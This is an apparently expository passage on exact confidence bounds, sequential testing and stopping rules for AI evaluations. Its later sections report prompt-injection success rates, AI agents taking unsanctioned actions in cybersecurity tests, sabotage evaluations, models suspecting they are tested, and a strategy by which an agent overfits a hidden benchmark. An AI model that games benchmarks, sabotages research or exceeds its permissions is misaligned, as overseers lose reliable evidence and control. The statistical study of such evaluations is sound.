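The Occam's Razor bound gets its name from choosing weights that favour simple classifiers, for example by halving the weight for each extra bit in a classifier's description. Langford wanted to bound a classifier's error using its own training examples, because examples held back for testing can't help to train it. He trained decision trees on all the data and used the Occam's Razor bound, then compared this with training on 80% of the data and using the test set bound on the rest. The Occam's Razor bound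 was sometimes lower than the test set bound on the smaller datasets, and it always excluded some error rates.

Langford also proves that nobody can improve the bound much without further information. For any weights, he constructs a problem in which the classifiers make their errors independently and at least one true rate is at or above its bound with probability at least δ − δ², or 4.75% when δ is 5%. If all the classifiers are identical, the evaluator is testing only one and the ordinary bound applies. Successive versions of one model, tested on the same prompts, probably fall between these two cases, so the split is likely to be more cautious than necessary.

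### Testing the winner again

The evaluator can avoid splitting the 5% error rate among the models by using the original results only to choose a model, then testing that model on fresh cases. If ten models are each tested on 100 cases and the chosen one has no successes, the split gives it an upper bound of 5.2%. If it also has no successes in 100 fresh cases, those cases alone give a bound of 2.95%, for a total of 1,100 runs. Reaching 2.95% with the split would take 177 cases with no successes. Because the evaluator doesn't know in advance which model will be chosen, all ten would need 177 cases each, or 1,770 runs.

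The drawback is that the selected model may do worse on the second test. If its true success rate is 1%, 100 fresh cases will produce no successes only 37% of the time.

The comparison changes if prompts are scarce but each can be run on every model. With 200 prompts and ten models, running every prompt on every model and splitting the error probability among the models gives a bound of 2.6% for a winner with clean results. Choosing the winner with 100 prompts and testing it on the other 100 gives 2.95% if that test is clean. With 20 models the two methods give the same bound, and with more than 20 the fresh test gives a lower one. Evaluators face the same choice when they use one dataset both to set a system's threshold and to certify the system.

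### Stopping at a favourable moment

An evaluator who checks the bound after every case can pick the most favorable sample size, much as a developer can pick the best model. For a 1% limit, four possible plans allow 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes in 299, 473, 628 and 773 cases. Each plan on its own passes a model just above the limit at most 5% of the time. But if the evaluator starts with 299 cases and extends the test to the next size whenever the model fails, such a model passes at one of the four checks 10.7% of the time. If the evaluator kept extending the test forever, the model would be certain to pass eventually. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that the observed rate will keep dropping, on rare occasions, far enough below the true rate that a fixed-size bound also falls below the true rate.

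Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, simulated this kind of checking with ordinary two-sided intervals. They generated 10,000 sequences of pass/fail results and recomputed the interval as each sequence grew from 100 to 4,000 cases. With a true rate of 90%, which is equivalent to 10% with successes and failures swapped, the 95% interval excluded the true rate at some point in 41% of sequences. In 12%, two intervals from the same sequence did not overlap. Raising the confidence level to 99.5% reduced the share of sequences in which the interval ever excluded the true rate to 7%.

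The mistake also occurs in published software. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that sample a system repeatedly until the interval for some probability is narrow enough. It reports that most of these methods use the full error probability again at every check, which invalidates their proofs. The paper's counterexample shows that some stopping rules are certain to end with a wrong interval, but it doesn't show that waiting for a narrow interval is one of them. With Hoeffding's formula for a single rate, for instance, the width depends only on the number of cases, so the stopping point is fixed in advance. For a rare event, however, an exact interval starts near zero and its width is almost the same as its upper limit, so waiting for a narrow interval means waiting for a low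 count.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents an early-stopping tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The tool stops an evaluation when a Bayesian interval is narrower than a chosen width. If the measured rate is below 1%, the interval must by default be five times narrower, to give the test more chance to catch rare successes. In nine validation runs of about 2,000 trials each, the tool would have skipped 57% to 97% of the trials. Scores from the shortened runs differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

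These runs compare a full test with its own opening part, so they don't measure how often the interval misses the true rate. None had a rate low enough to trigger the extra caution, which Pilditch tested separately. The tool looks useful for estimating ordinary performance without running the full test, but its intervals lack the exact bound's guarantee.

### Stopping rules that do no harm

An evaluator using the 299-case plan can stop at the first success, because the remaining cases can't change the verdict. They can also check results as they arrive and, while there are no successes, stop after any number of cases n and report the usual bound, 1 − δ^(1/n). This works as long as they don't lower the bound after the first success. The bound is below the true success rate p only if the run stays clean until (1 − p)ⁿ is below δ, and the probability of that is below δ.

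Suppose instead that the evaluator's rule is to stop at the third success, which comes at case 100. The number of successes is now fixed and the number of cases is random. A late third success is evidence of a low success rate, so the upper bound is the largest rate p at which the third success would come at case 100 or later with probability at least δ. This happens exactly when the first 99 cases contain at most 2 successes, so the bound is the same as for 2 successes in 99 cases, or 6.2%.

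An evaluator who ignores this stopping rule and applies the ordinary formula to 3 successes in 100 cases gets an upper bound of 7.6%, which is higher than necessary but still valid. The lower bound is 0.8% either way. The rule's main disadvantage is that it can take a long time. At a true rate of 0.1%, the third success takes 3,000 cases on average.

An evaluator who wants a few chances to stop can plan the checks and split δ among them. *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion* (2013) gives such a stopping rule, with a Clopper–Pearson interval at each planned stage. If δ = 5% is split equally among four checks, the first check needs 437 cases with no successes to support a 1% upper limit, compared with 299 for a single check.

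### Bounds that hold at every moment

A confidence sequence gives a bound after every case, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of these bounds hold simultaneously. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) notes that this is equivalent to having a valid bound at every stopping time. The evaluator can therefore stop for any reason, including that the result looks good.

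Herbert Robbins and colleagues developed the idea in the 1960s. For pass/fail data, one can build an upper bound by comparing each candidate rate p with the rates below it. After k successes in n cases, calculate

R(p) = [average of θ^k · (1 − θ)^(n − k) over all θ from 0 to p] / [p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)]

A large R(p) means that lower rates fit the results much better than p does. The upper bound is the rate at which R(p) reaches 1/δ (20 at 95% confidence).

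To see why this works, let p be the true rate and consider every sequence of results that ends when R(p) first reaches 20. Each sequence is at least 20 times as probable under the average of the lower rates as under p. No sequence is the beginning of another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 under the average, and therefore to at most 1/20 under p. That second sum is the probability that the bound ever falls below the true rate, however long the test continues.

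R(p) rises with p, so bisection finds the bound:

```python
from scipy.stats import beta, binom

def upper_anytime(k, n, delta=0.05):
    lo, hi = 0.0, 1.0
    for _ in range(50):
        p = (lo + hi) / 2
        average = beta.cdf(p, k + 1, n - k + 1) / ((n + 1) * p)
        if delta * average < binom.pmf(k, n, p):
            lo = p
        else:
            hi = p
    return hi
```

Pace and Salvan describe a two-sided version that averages over all rates from 0 to 1. Averaging only over lower rates makes the bound one-sided and lower, and *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) derives one-sided bounds in a similar way, by cutting off part of a beta distribution. The table compares 95% upper bounds:

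| Result | Exact, fixed n | Sequence, average over lower rates | Sequence, average over all rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | 2.95% | 4.4% | 7.3% |
| 3 in 100 | 7.6% | 10.3% | 13.0% |
| 0 in 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.45% | 0.99% |
| 30 in 1,000 | 4.0% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

With the one-sided sequence, the evaluator needs 449 clean cases instead of 299 to support a 1% limit. In return, if a success occurs at case 200, the evaluator can continue testing until the bound falls below the limit. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) proves that an evaluator who stops this way wrongly declares a rate to be below the limit with probability at most δ.

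The averages above weight all rates equally, but the evaluator can choose other weights before the test. If the all-rates version uses a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which has a mean of 1%, its bound after 100 clean cases falls from 7.3% to 3.6%. *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) explains that each confidence sequence is tighter than the alternatives at some sample sizes and looser at others, so no choice of weights is best at every sample size.

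Kueffner and colleagues found that confidence sequences outperformed methods that split δ among successive checks. Their software needed on average one-fiftieth as many samples as earlier tools, although part of this gain came from a better way of choosing what to sample. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies confidence sequences to benchmark scores and uses predictions based on past results to choose the next questions.

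### Agents that accept their own changes

Some AI agents improve themselves by proposing a change, running a benchmark and keeping the change if the score rises. This combines several of the problems above, because the agent picks the best of several candidates, tests again in every round and bases later proposals on earlier results from the same tasks.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance rule called REUSE that allows for all of this. The rule applies the exact sign test to the tasks where either the candidate or the current version succeeds, but not both, and accepts the candidate only if the one-sided p-value is very small.

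How small depends on the history. In round t, after a accepted changes and with K candidates per round, the error probability for each comparison is

δ / [t(t + 1) · (a + 1)(a + 2) · C(t − 1, a) · K^(a + 1)]

REUSE allots half of this to the sign test. The agent learns only which candidate, if any, passed, so there are C(t − 1, a) · K^a possible histories with a acceptances. Given the history, the agent's next proposals do not otherwise depend on the benchmark. Before looking at the benchmark, one can therefore list every comparison that might occur and give each its own share of δ, as in the Occam's Razor bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change improves performance on the wider population of tasks.

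Suppose the agent uses separate development data to narrow its candidates to one (K = 1), and the two versions disagree on 100 tasks. At δ = 5%, the candidate needs 63 wins in the first round and 70 in the fourth, after three acceptances. An ordinary 5% test would require 59 in every round.

REUSE uses the other half of the error probability for a lower bound on the size of the improvement. The improvement equals (2q − 1) · d, where d is the probability that the two versions disagree on a random task and q is the probability that the candidate wins a disagreement. Clopper–Pearson lower bounds on q and d give a lower bound on the product, provided the bound on q is above ½. REUSE also calculates a bound from the variance of the score differences and uses the higher of the two. Adding up the positive bounds for all accepted changes gives a guaranteed total improvement.

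Sun and colleagues tested the rule on software that classifies forest cover from map data. A small language model proposed changes to the software for 200 rounds, and the researchers judged each accepted change on 50,000 separate examples. These are the totals from 30 runs with a benchmark of 2,000 examples:

| Acceptance rule | Changes accepted | Changes that did not help | Average final gain in accuracy |
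|---|---|---|---|
| Highest benchmark score | 390 | 75 | 7.0 points |
| A 5% test for each candidate | 193 | 4 | 6.5 points |
| 5% split equally over 1,600 comparisons | 38 | 0 | 2.4 points |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.0 points |

The careless rule and REUSE produced equally good software, but the benchmark overstated the final gain by 0.43 points under the careless rule, compared with 0.05 under REUSE. However, the guaranteed gain was much smaller than the real one, averaging 0.7 points in ten further runs when the software had improved by 6.4.

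The 5% guarantee comes from the proof, and the experiment is too small to confirm it. REUSE made no false acceptances in 30 runs, so the exact 95% upper bound on the share of runs with a false acceptance is 9.5%. The equal split also made none, so the results don't show that counting histories was necessary here. REUSE's advantage over the equal split seems to come mostly from combining changes on development data before submitting them. Sun and colleagues also tested a variant that used the benchmark in every round, and it accepted only 30 changes in 30 runs, fewer than the equal split.

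An agent can learn about a benchmark even from yes-or-no answers. Sun and colleagues describe an agent that attaches random adjustments to small real improvements and notes which ones pass. The adjustments that pass tend to suit the benchmark's tasks by chance. The agent then combines them into one candidate that scores well but is no better on new tasks. This strategy defeats a broad class of rules whose acceptance threshold rises too slowly with the number of accepted changes.

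Fresh test cases in each round prevent this kind of overfitting. *RubricWorld* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them for a system that edits a language model's instructions for grading student work. Exact one-sided bounds on unused answers must show that an edit corrects at least 80% of the targeted errors and spoils at most 8% of the decisions that were right. *RubricWorld* splits δ among these requirements. Accepting an edit does not require the split, because the edit has to meet every requirement, but the split makes all the published bounds valid together. The guarantee covers one edit at a time, so a guarantee over many rounds would require a further split, even with fresh data.

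An outside safety evaluator with a hidden test can use the same counting argument. Suppose a developer may submit up to 20 versions of a model, hears only "fail" after each one that has any successes, and stops at the first clean result. Only one history leads to each submission, so the bound has to cover at most 20 versions. If the test has 1,000 cases, the bound for the version that passes is 0.60%, compared with 0.30% for a single submission. If the evaluator also reveals the number of successes each time, the developer can use that number to choose the next model, and there are up to 1,000¹⁹ possible histories before the last submission. Splitting the allowed error probability equally among the 20 submissions, and then equally among the histories within each, gives a bound of 12.8% for a clean twentieth version. Sun and colleagues point out that reused benchmarks often show less overfitting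 than such worst-case calculations allow for, but the evaluator can't tell from the hidden test alone whether that is true of a particular developer.

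## How have evaluations of AI systems used exact bounds?

Most AI safety benchmarks produce the pass/fail counts needed to compute exact bounds, but they typically report no interval. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail proportions.

The same review says that 198 benchmarks (94%) acknowledge uncertainty, but a disclaimer that names any source of uncertainty, such as random variation in the model's answers or disagreement between graders, is enough to qualify. The review's coding table doesn't record whether a benchmark gives an interval. Benchmarks that go beyond a disclaimer mostly check their graders, for instance by measuring how often annotators agree, and a few report 95% intervals or bounds from concentration inequalities. One author coded the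 benchmarks and a second checked the coding, and Yu and colleagues describe the counts as indicative.

Their checklist for benchmark designers rates reporting an interval as low effort. It also recommends adjusting each failure rate for how common that kind of request is in real use, by multiplying the two. This is a sensible idea, but multiplying the observed rate gives zero whenever a category has no failures, however few prompts it contains. An upper bound avoids this. Hateful or toxic requests make up about 0.14% of real queries in the review's example. If none of 100 such prompts produced a failure, the exact 95% bound of 2.95% would become about 4 failures per 100,000 queries, assuming that the 0.14% is accurate and the prompts are typical. (The review's own table needs a correction. It gives adjusted rates of 1.15% for violence and extremism and 0.12% for sexual content, but its formula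 gives 0.15% and 0.90%, which reverses their order.)

### Many answers to one prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* applies the exact method to a single fixed prompt. It counts harmful answers, and all the randomness comes from how the model picks its words. Each answer starts afresh from the same prompt, so the answers are independent and have the same probability of being harmful, which is true in few safety evaluations. However, the bound covers only that prompt and the settings used.

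The paper's introductory example uses two-sided 99% intervals at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. At a temperature of 0.7 the model gave no harmful answers, so the lower limit stayed at zero, because a model that never gives a harmful answer would have produced the same data. At 1.0 it gave four harmful answers, and the limits jumped when they appeared. The paper counts these jumps as a shortcoming, but an upper bound should rise with new evidence of harm. The problem with monitoring such an interval as the sample grows is that its guarantee applies only to one sample size chosen in advance.

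The main experiments use 95% intervals and a budget of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for each method. The published limits imply the counts below, all at a temperature of 1.0 with the model choosing among its ten likeliest tokens at each step:

| Model and request | Harmful answers | Exact two-sided interval | Lower bound from tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | 0 of about 12 | 0 to 26.4% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
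| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients of an explosive | 0 of about 69 | 0 to 5.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ways to rob a bank | 4 of about 46 | 2.4% to 20.7% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The last column comes from the paper's own method, which gives a lower bound with no error probability. It treats the model's possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds one token and has the probability the model assigns to that token. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole text. The method also relies on the assumption that every continuation of a harmful partial answer is harmful. A program can therefore explore part of the tree and add up the probabilities of the separate harmful branches it finds. The total can't exceed the true rate, because the unexplored branches could only add to it.

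The full tree is far too large to explore, so the program searches only part of it. To guide the search, the researchers average the model's internal activations over 64 harmful answers and over 64 harmless ones, and use the difference between the two averages as the harmful direction. The search favours partial answers that are probable and whose activations point in that direction. If the direction is poor, the search finds less harm, but the bound is still valid.

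The search proves that Phi-4 can give a listed ingredient, but the lower limit it sets on the rate is 2 in 100 trillion, which for most purposes is no different from zero. In the third row, where ordinary sampling found harm, the exact lower limit is millions of times higher than the one from the search. The search is therefore most useful when sampling finds nothing and someone needs an example of a harmful answer, perhaps to train the model against it.

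The paper concludes from the harmful answers it found that the model cannot be certified as safe. This follows only if certification requires a harmful-answer rate of exactly zero. If the limit is 1%, the decision depends on the upper bound. With 12 answers, all harmless, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 22%, and lowering it to 1% would take 299 answers, all harmless. The tree could also give an upper bound, although the paper uses it only for lower bounds. Subtracting the total probability of complete harmless answers from 1 gives an upper bound that holds with certainty, and this bound could be low for a model that nearly always gives the same refusal.

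The certainty also depends on the definition of harm. In these three experiments, an answer counts as harmful if it contains a word from a list. The list for the bank robbery prompt includes "fire" and "gun", so a refusal that mentioned a gun would count as harmful.

### Robot policies tested a few dozen times

In robotics, success is usually good, so the useful bound is a lower one. Trials on real hardware are expensive, and Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, observed that researchers commonly ran fewer than 50. The team tested a policy, the program that controls a robot, which had learned from human demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. The demonstrations had no other objects on the table, but the team added some and ran 50 trials in each of two settings.

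The robot succeeded 4 times when another object was red and 38 times when no other object was. The published 95% lower bounds on its success rate are 3.5% and 64.1%, respectively. A user who requires a success rate of 60% could therefore deploy the robot only when no other object is red.

These are randomised bounds of the kind Stevens proposed. The ordinary exact bounds are 2.8% and 64.0%, which lead to the same decision. Under the exact method, 37 successes in 50 would also have met the 60% requirement, but 36 would not, even though 36 in 50 is an observed rate of 72%.

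Vincent and colleagues checked their method on five simulated tasks. For each task, they calculated 100 bounds at 95% confidence, each from 40 trials, and 90 to 97 of them held. They also recommend writing a test plan before the first trial, and note that the assumptions break if, for example, testers continue until enough trials succeed or let the light change as the sun sets.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of trials needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a small number of real trials with many simulated ones. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compares policies using tests that remain valid when the evaluator stops early. These tests needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests. The paper also found that scores for partial progress distinguish two policies faster than pass/fail results.

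*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) suggests about 100 real trials for reporting a single success rate, which keeps a Wilson interval to roughly ten percentage points on either side. Many experiments are still much smaller. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which uses language models to help generate robot policies, runs ten trials per method and task and publishes the Wilson interval for every possible count. For ten successes in ten trials, its two-sided 95% interval starts at 72%, while the exact one starts at 69%. The one-sided exact lower bound is 74%. For a claim that the success rate is at least 70%, the choice between one side and two thus matters as much as the choice of formula, and both should be made before the trials.

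### Deciding when a model should answer

Wang and colleagues use the exact bound in their system, COIN, to set the uncertainty threshold above which a model abstains. The user chooses the highest acceptable error rate among the answers the model gives. For each candidate threshold, COIN counts the accepted answers (n) and the wrong ones among them (k) on calibration questions with known answers, then calculates the bound with δ = 0.05. It uses the highest threshold whose bound does not exceed the user's limit.

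Suppose the limit is 15% and a threshold accepts 1,000 calibration answers. The threshold passes with at most 131 wrong answers under the exact bound, and at most 111 under the variant that uses Hoeffding's formula. The exact bound can therefore allow a higher threshold, so the system can answer more questions.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions with five language models on 10,956 multiple-choice questions and 2,000 trivia questions. They used half of each set for calibration and averaged the results over 100 trials. Both versions kept average error on the other half below the limit, and the exact version's error was closer to the limit. At a limit of 15%, the exact version kept 85% of one model's correct multiple-choice answers, 36 percentage points more than an earlier method.

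One of their comparisons seems to contradict this. For another model, with a limit of 25%, the Hoeffding version kept 92% of the correct answers and the exact version only 79%. But Hoeffding's bound is never lower than the exact one for the same counts, so it can't accept more answers on the same calibration data. The difference must come from the scoring, because Wang and colleagues record a trial as keeping 0% whenever the error rate on the test questions exceeds the limit. The exact version allows an error rate just below the limit, so chance variation in the test questions pushes it over more often, even if its true error rate is acceptable. The looser Hoeffding bound scores better because it leaves more room for that variation.

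A more serious concern is that searching for a threshold may invalidate the 95% guarantee. Calculating many bounds and choosing a favourable one is the same mistake as testing ten models and reporting the best. Wang and colleagues try to prevent it by requiring every lower threshold to pass as well. Their logic is sound, but the lowest threshold might accept only one calibration answer. Even if that answer is right, the upper bound on the error rate is 95%, so the published rule would reject every useful threshold unless many answers tied for the lowest uncertainty. The method did accept answers in the experiments, so the software presumably follows a somewhat different rule.

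This is easy to fix. The developer lists the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration results, starting with one that should accept plenty of answers (at least 19 for a 15% limit, since fewer can't pass even if all are right). The program works upward and stops at the first threshold that fails. It can go wrong only if it passes the first threshold on the list whose true error rate is above the limit. The probability of that is at most δ, so δ doesn't need to be split among the thresholds.

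*SAFER* (2025) lets a model sample several answers to a question and uses the same bound on the probability that none of them is acceptable.

### Recomputing published counts

Reports on particular models often give a count or a percentage without a measure of its precision. Readers can easily compute the bound themselves if the report identifies the independent cases, but reports often don't.

In February 2026 Anthropic published the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack, which hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, had a 0% success rate across 200 attempts in a coding environment. If the attempts were independent, the exact 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 1.5%.

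The attempts are probably not independent. In a second environment, where the agent used a graphical interface and had no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attacks had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attack would have succeeded in practically every scenario long before then. The remaining 21.4% suggests that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so each scenario should count as one case.

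In the article, the rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These are 11/14 and 8/14 to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, so the test may have used 14 scenarios. If the coding test also used 14, and they were a random sample of the scenarios an attacker might try, the upper bound on the share in which an attack would succeed within 200 attempts is 19.3%.

The coding environment still looks far safer than the graphical one, with 0 of 14 against 11 of 14, but 0 of 14 is too little evidence to say that the attack fails every time. The evidence for the safeguards would also be weak, even if they stopped the attack in three scenarios and made none worse, because the exact sign test would give a two-sided p-value of 0.25.

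In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The run is the natural unit here because one agent can take several related actions in a run. Counting each of the 10 runs as a success gives an observed rate of 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the one-sided 95% lower and upper bounds are 4.5% and 13.5%.

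The pooled upper bound of 13.5% would be misleading if applied to a particular model. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, notes that the runs covered seven models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, so Mythos 5 must account for eight or nine of the ten runs with such actions. If each model had about 17 runs, eight runs with unsanctioned actions would give Mythos 5 a *lower* bound of 26%, almost twice the pooled upper bound. The upper bound for each of the five models with no unsanctioned actions would be 16.2%, which is also higher than the pooled bound. At most, the pooled bound limits the average rate for that mix of models under those conditions, which included internet access and disabled misuse filters.

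AISI has also published results with no successes. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues placed four Claude models in simulated research jobs at an AI company and found no unprompted sabotage. The upper bound on each model's sabotage rate depends on the number of independent scenarios it was tested in. The 95% upper bound is 9.5% after 30 scenarios without sabotage and 1.0% after 300.

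An earlier AISI study of the same kind shows why even a count of zero needs an explanation of how it was counted. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used one language model to run the scenarios and play the user. That model could rewind a conversation and try another approach, so a scenario could have several branches. The researchers measured awareness of being tested in the last branch, in any branch, and as an average over branches. For sabotage, they counted a scenario as flagged if their automated grader saw sabotage in at least one branch. This is the right choice for an exact bound because each scenario then counts as one case with a yes-or-no result.

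The automated grader flagged some scenarios. People reviewed a subset of those and found that all the ones they checked were false alarms. A strict upper bound has to count the flagged scenarios that nobody reviewed as successes. Suppose a test had 200 scenarios, the grader flagged ten, and people reviewed and cleared five. Counting the other five as sabotage would give a bound of 5.2%, compared with 1.5% for a count of zero. Reviewing those five transcripts would show whether they should be counted. The bound would still leave out any sabotage that the grader failed to flag.

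Some of the models also said they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. One cautious option is to count only the scenarios where the model did not voice this suspicion. With 300 clean scenarios and Sonnet's rate, this would leave 191 and raise the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%, though the bound would then apply only to situations where the model does not voice suspicion.

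Souly and colleagues describe their findings as initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage and warn that a model might wait until it was confident it would not be caught. That conclusion is modest enough that it still holds after the recalculation. Supporting a claim that sabotage occurs in less than 1% of research tasks would require knowing the number of scenarios, reviewing every flagged case and arguing that the scenarios represent real use.

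### A reporting template

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) is a nearly ideal example of how to report an exact bound. It bounds the rate at which a system that detects AI-written text falsely flags documents written by people. The paper states that a 0.1% limit requires 2,995 clean documents and lists the conditions for relying on that number: a system and audit size fixed in advance, documents that were not used to build the system, no early stopping and no shared authorship.

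These conditions cover most of what a reader needs in order to check a bound. The template below adds the grader and the number of claims, with entries for an invented evaluation:

| Field | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What counts as a success, and within how many attempts | The agent sends private data to an outside address at least once during a task |
| Population | Where the cases come from, how the evaluator chose them, and the model version and settings | A random sample of tasks from June's user logs, run with the deployed model and settings |
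| n | The number of independent cases, and the runs of each | 500 tasks, one run each |
| k | The number of cases in which the event occurred | 0 |
| δ | The error probability for this claim, and whether the bound has one side or two | 1%, one-sided |
| Bound | The method and the value, rounded upward | Exact upper bound, 0.92% |
| Grader | Who or what judged the cases, and the share of real successes it detects | Two people read every transcript; they caught all 40 planted leaks |
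| Stopping rule | When the evaluator chose n, and what could have ended the test early | Fixed at 500 before the first run |
| Number of claims | How many bounds the evaluator calculated, and how they share the total error probability | Five, sharing a total of 5% equally |

The grader entry shows why it helps to give counts. The grader caught all 40 planted leaks, which supports a detection rate of at least 92.7% at 95% confidence, not 100%.

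A summary of this evaluation could read: "In 500 randomly chosen user tasks, two reviewers saw no leaks of private data. The exact 99% upper confidence bound on the share of such tasks in which they would detect a leak is 0.92%."
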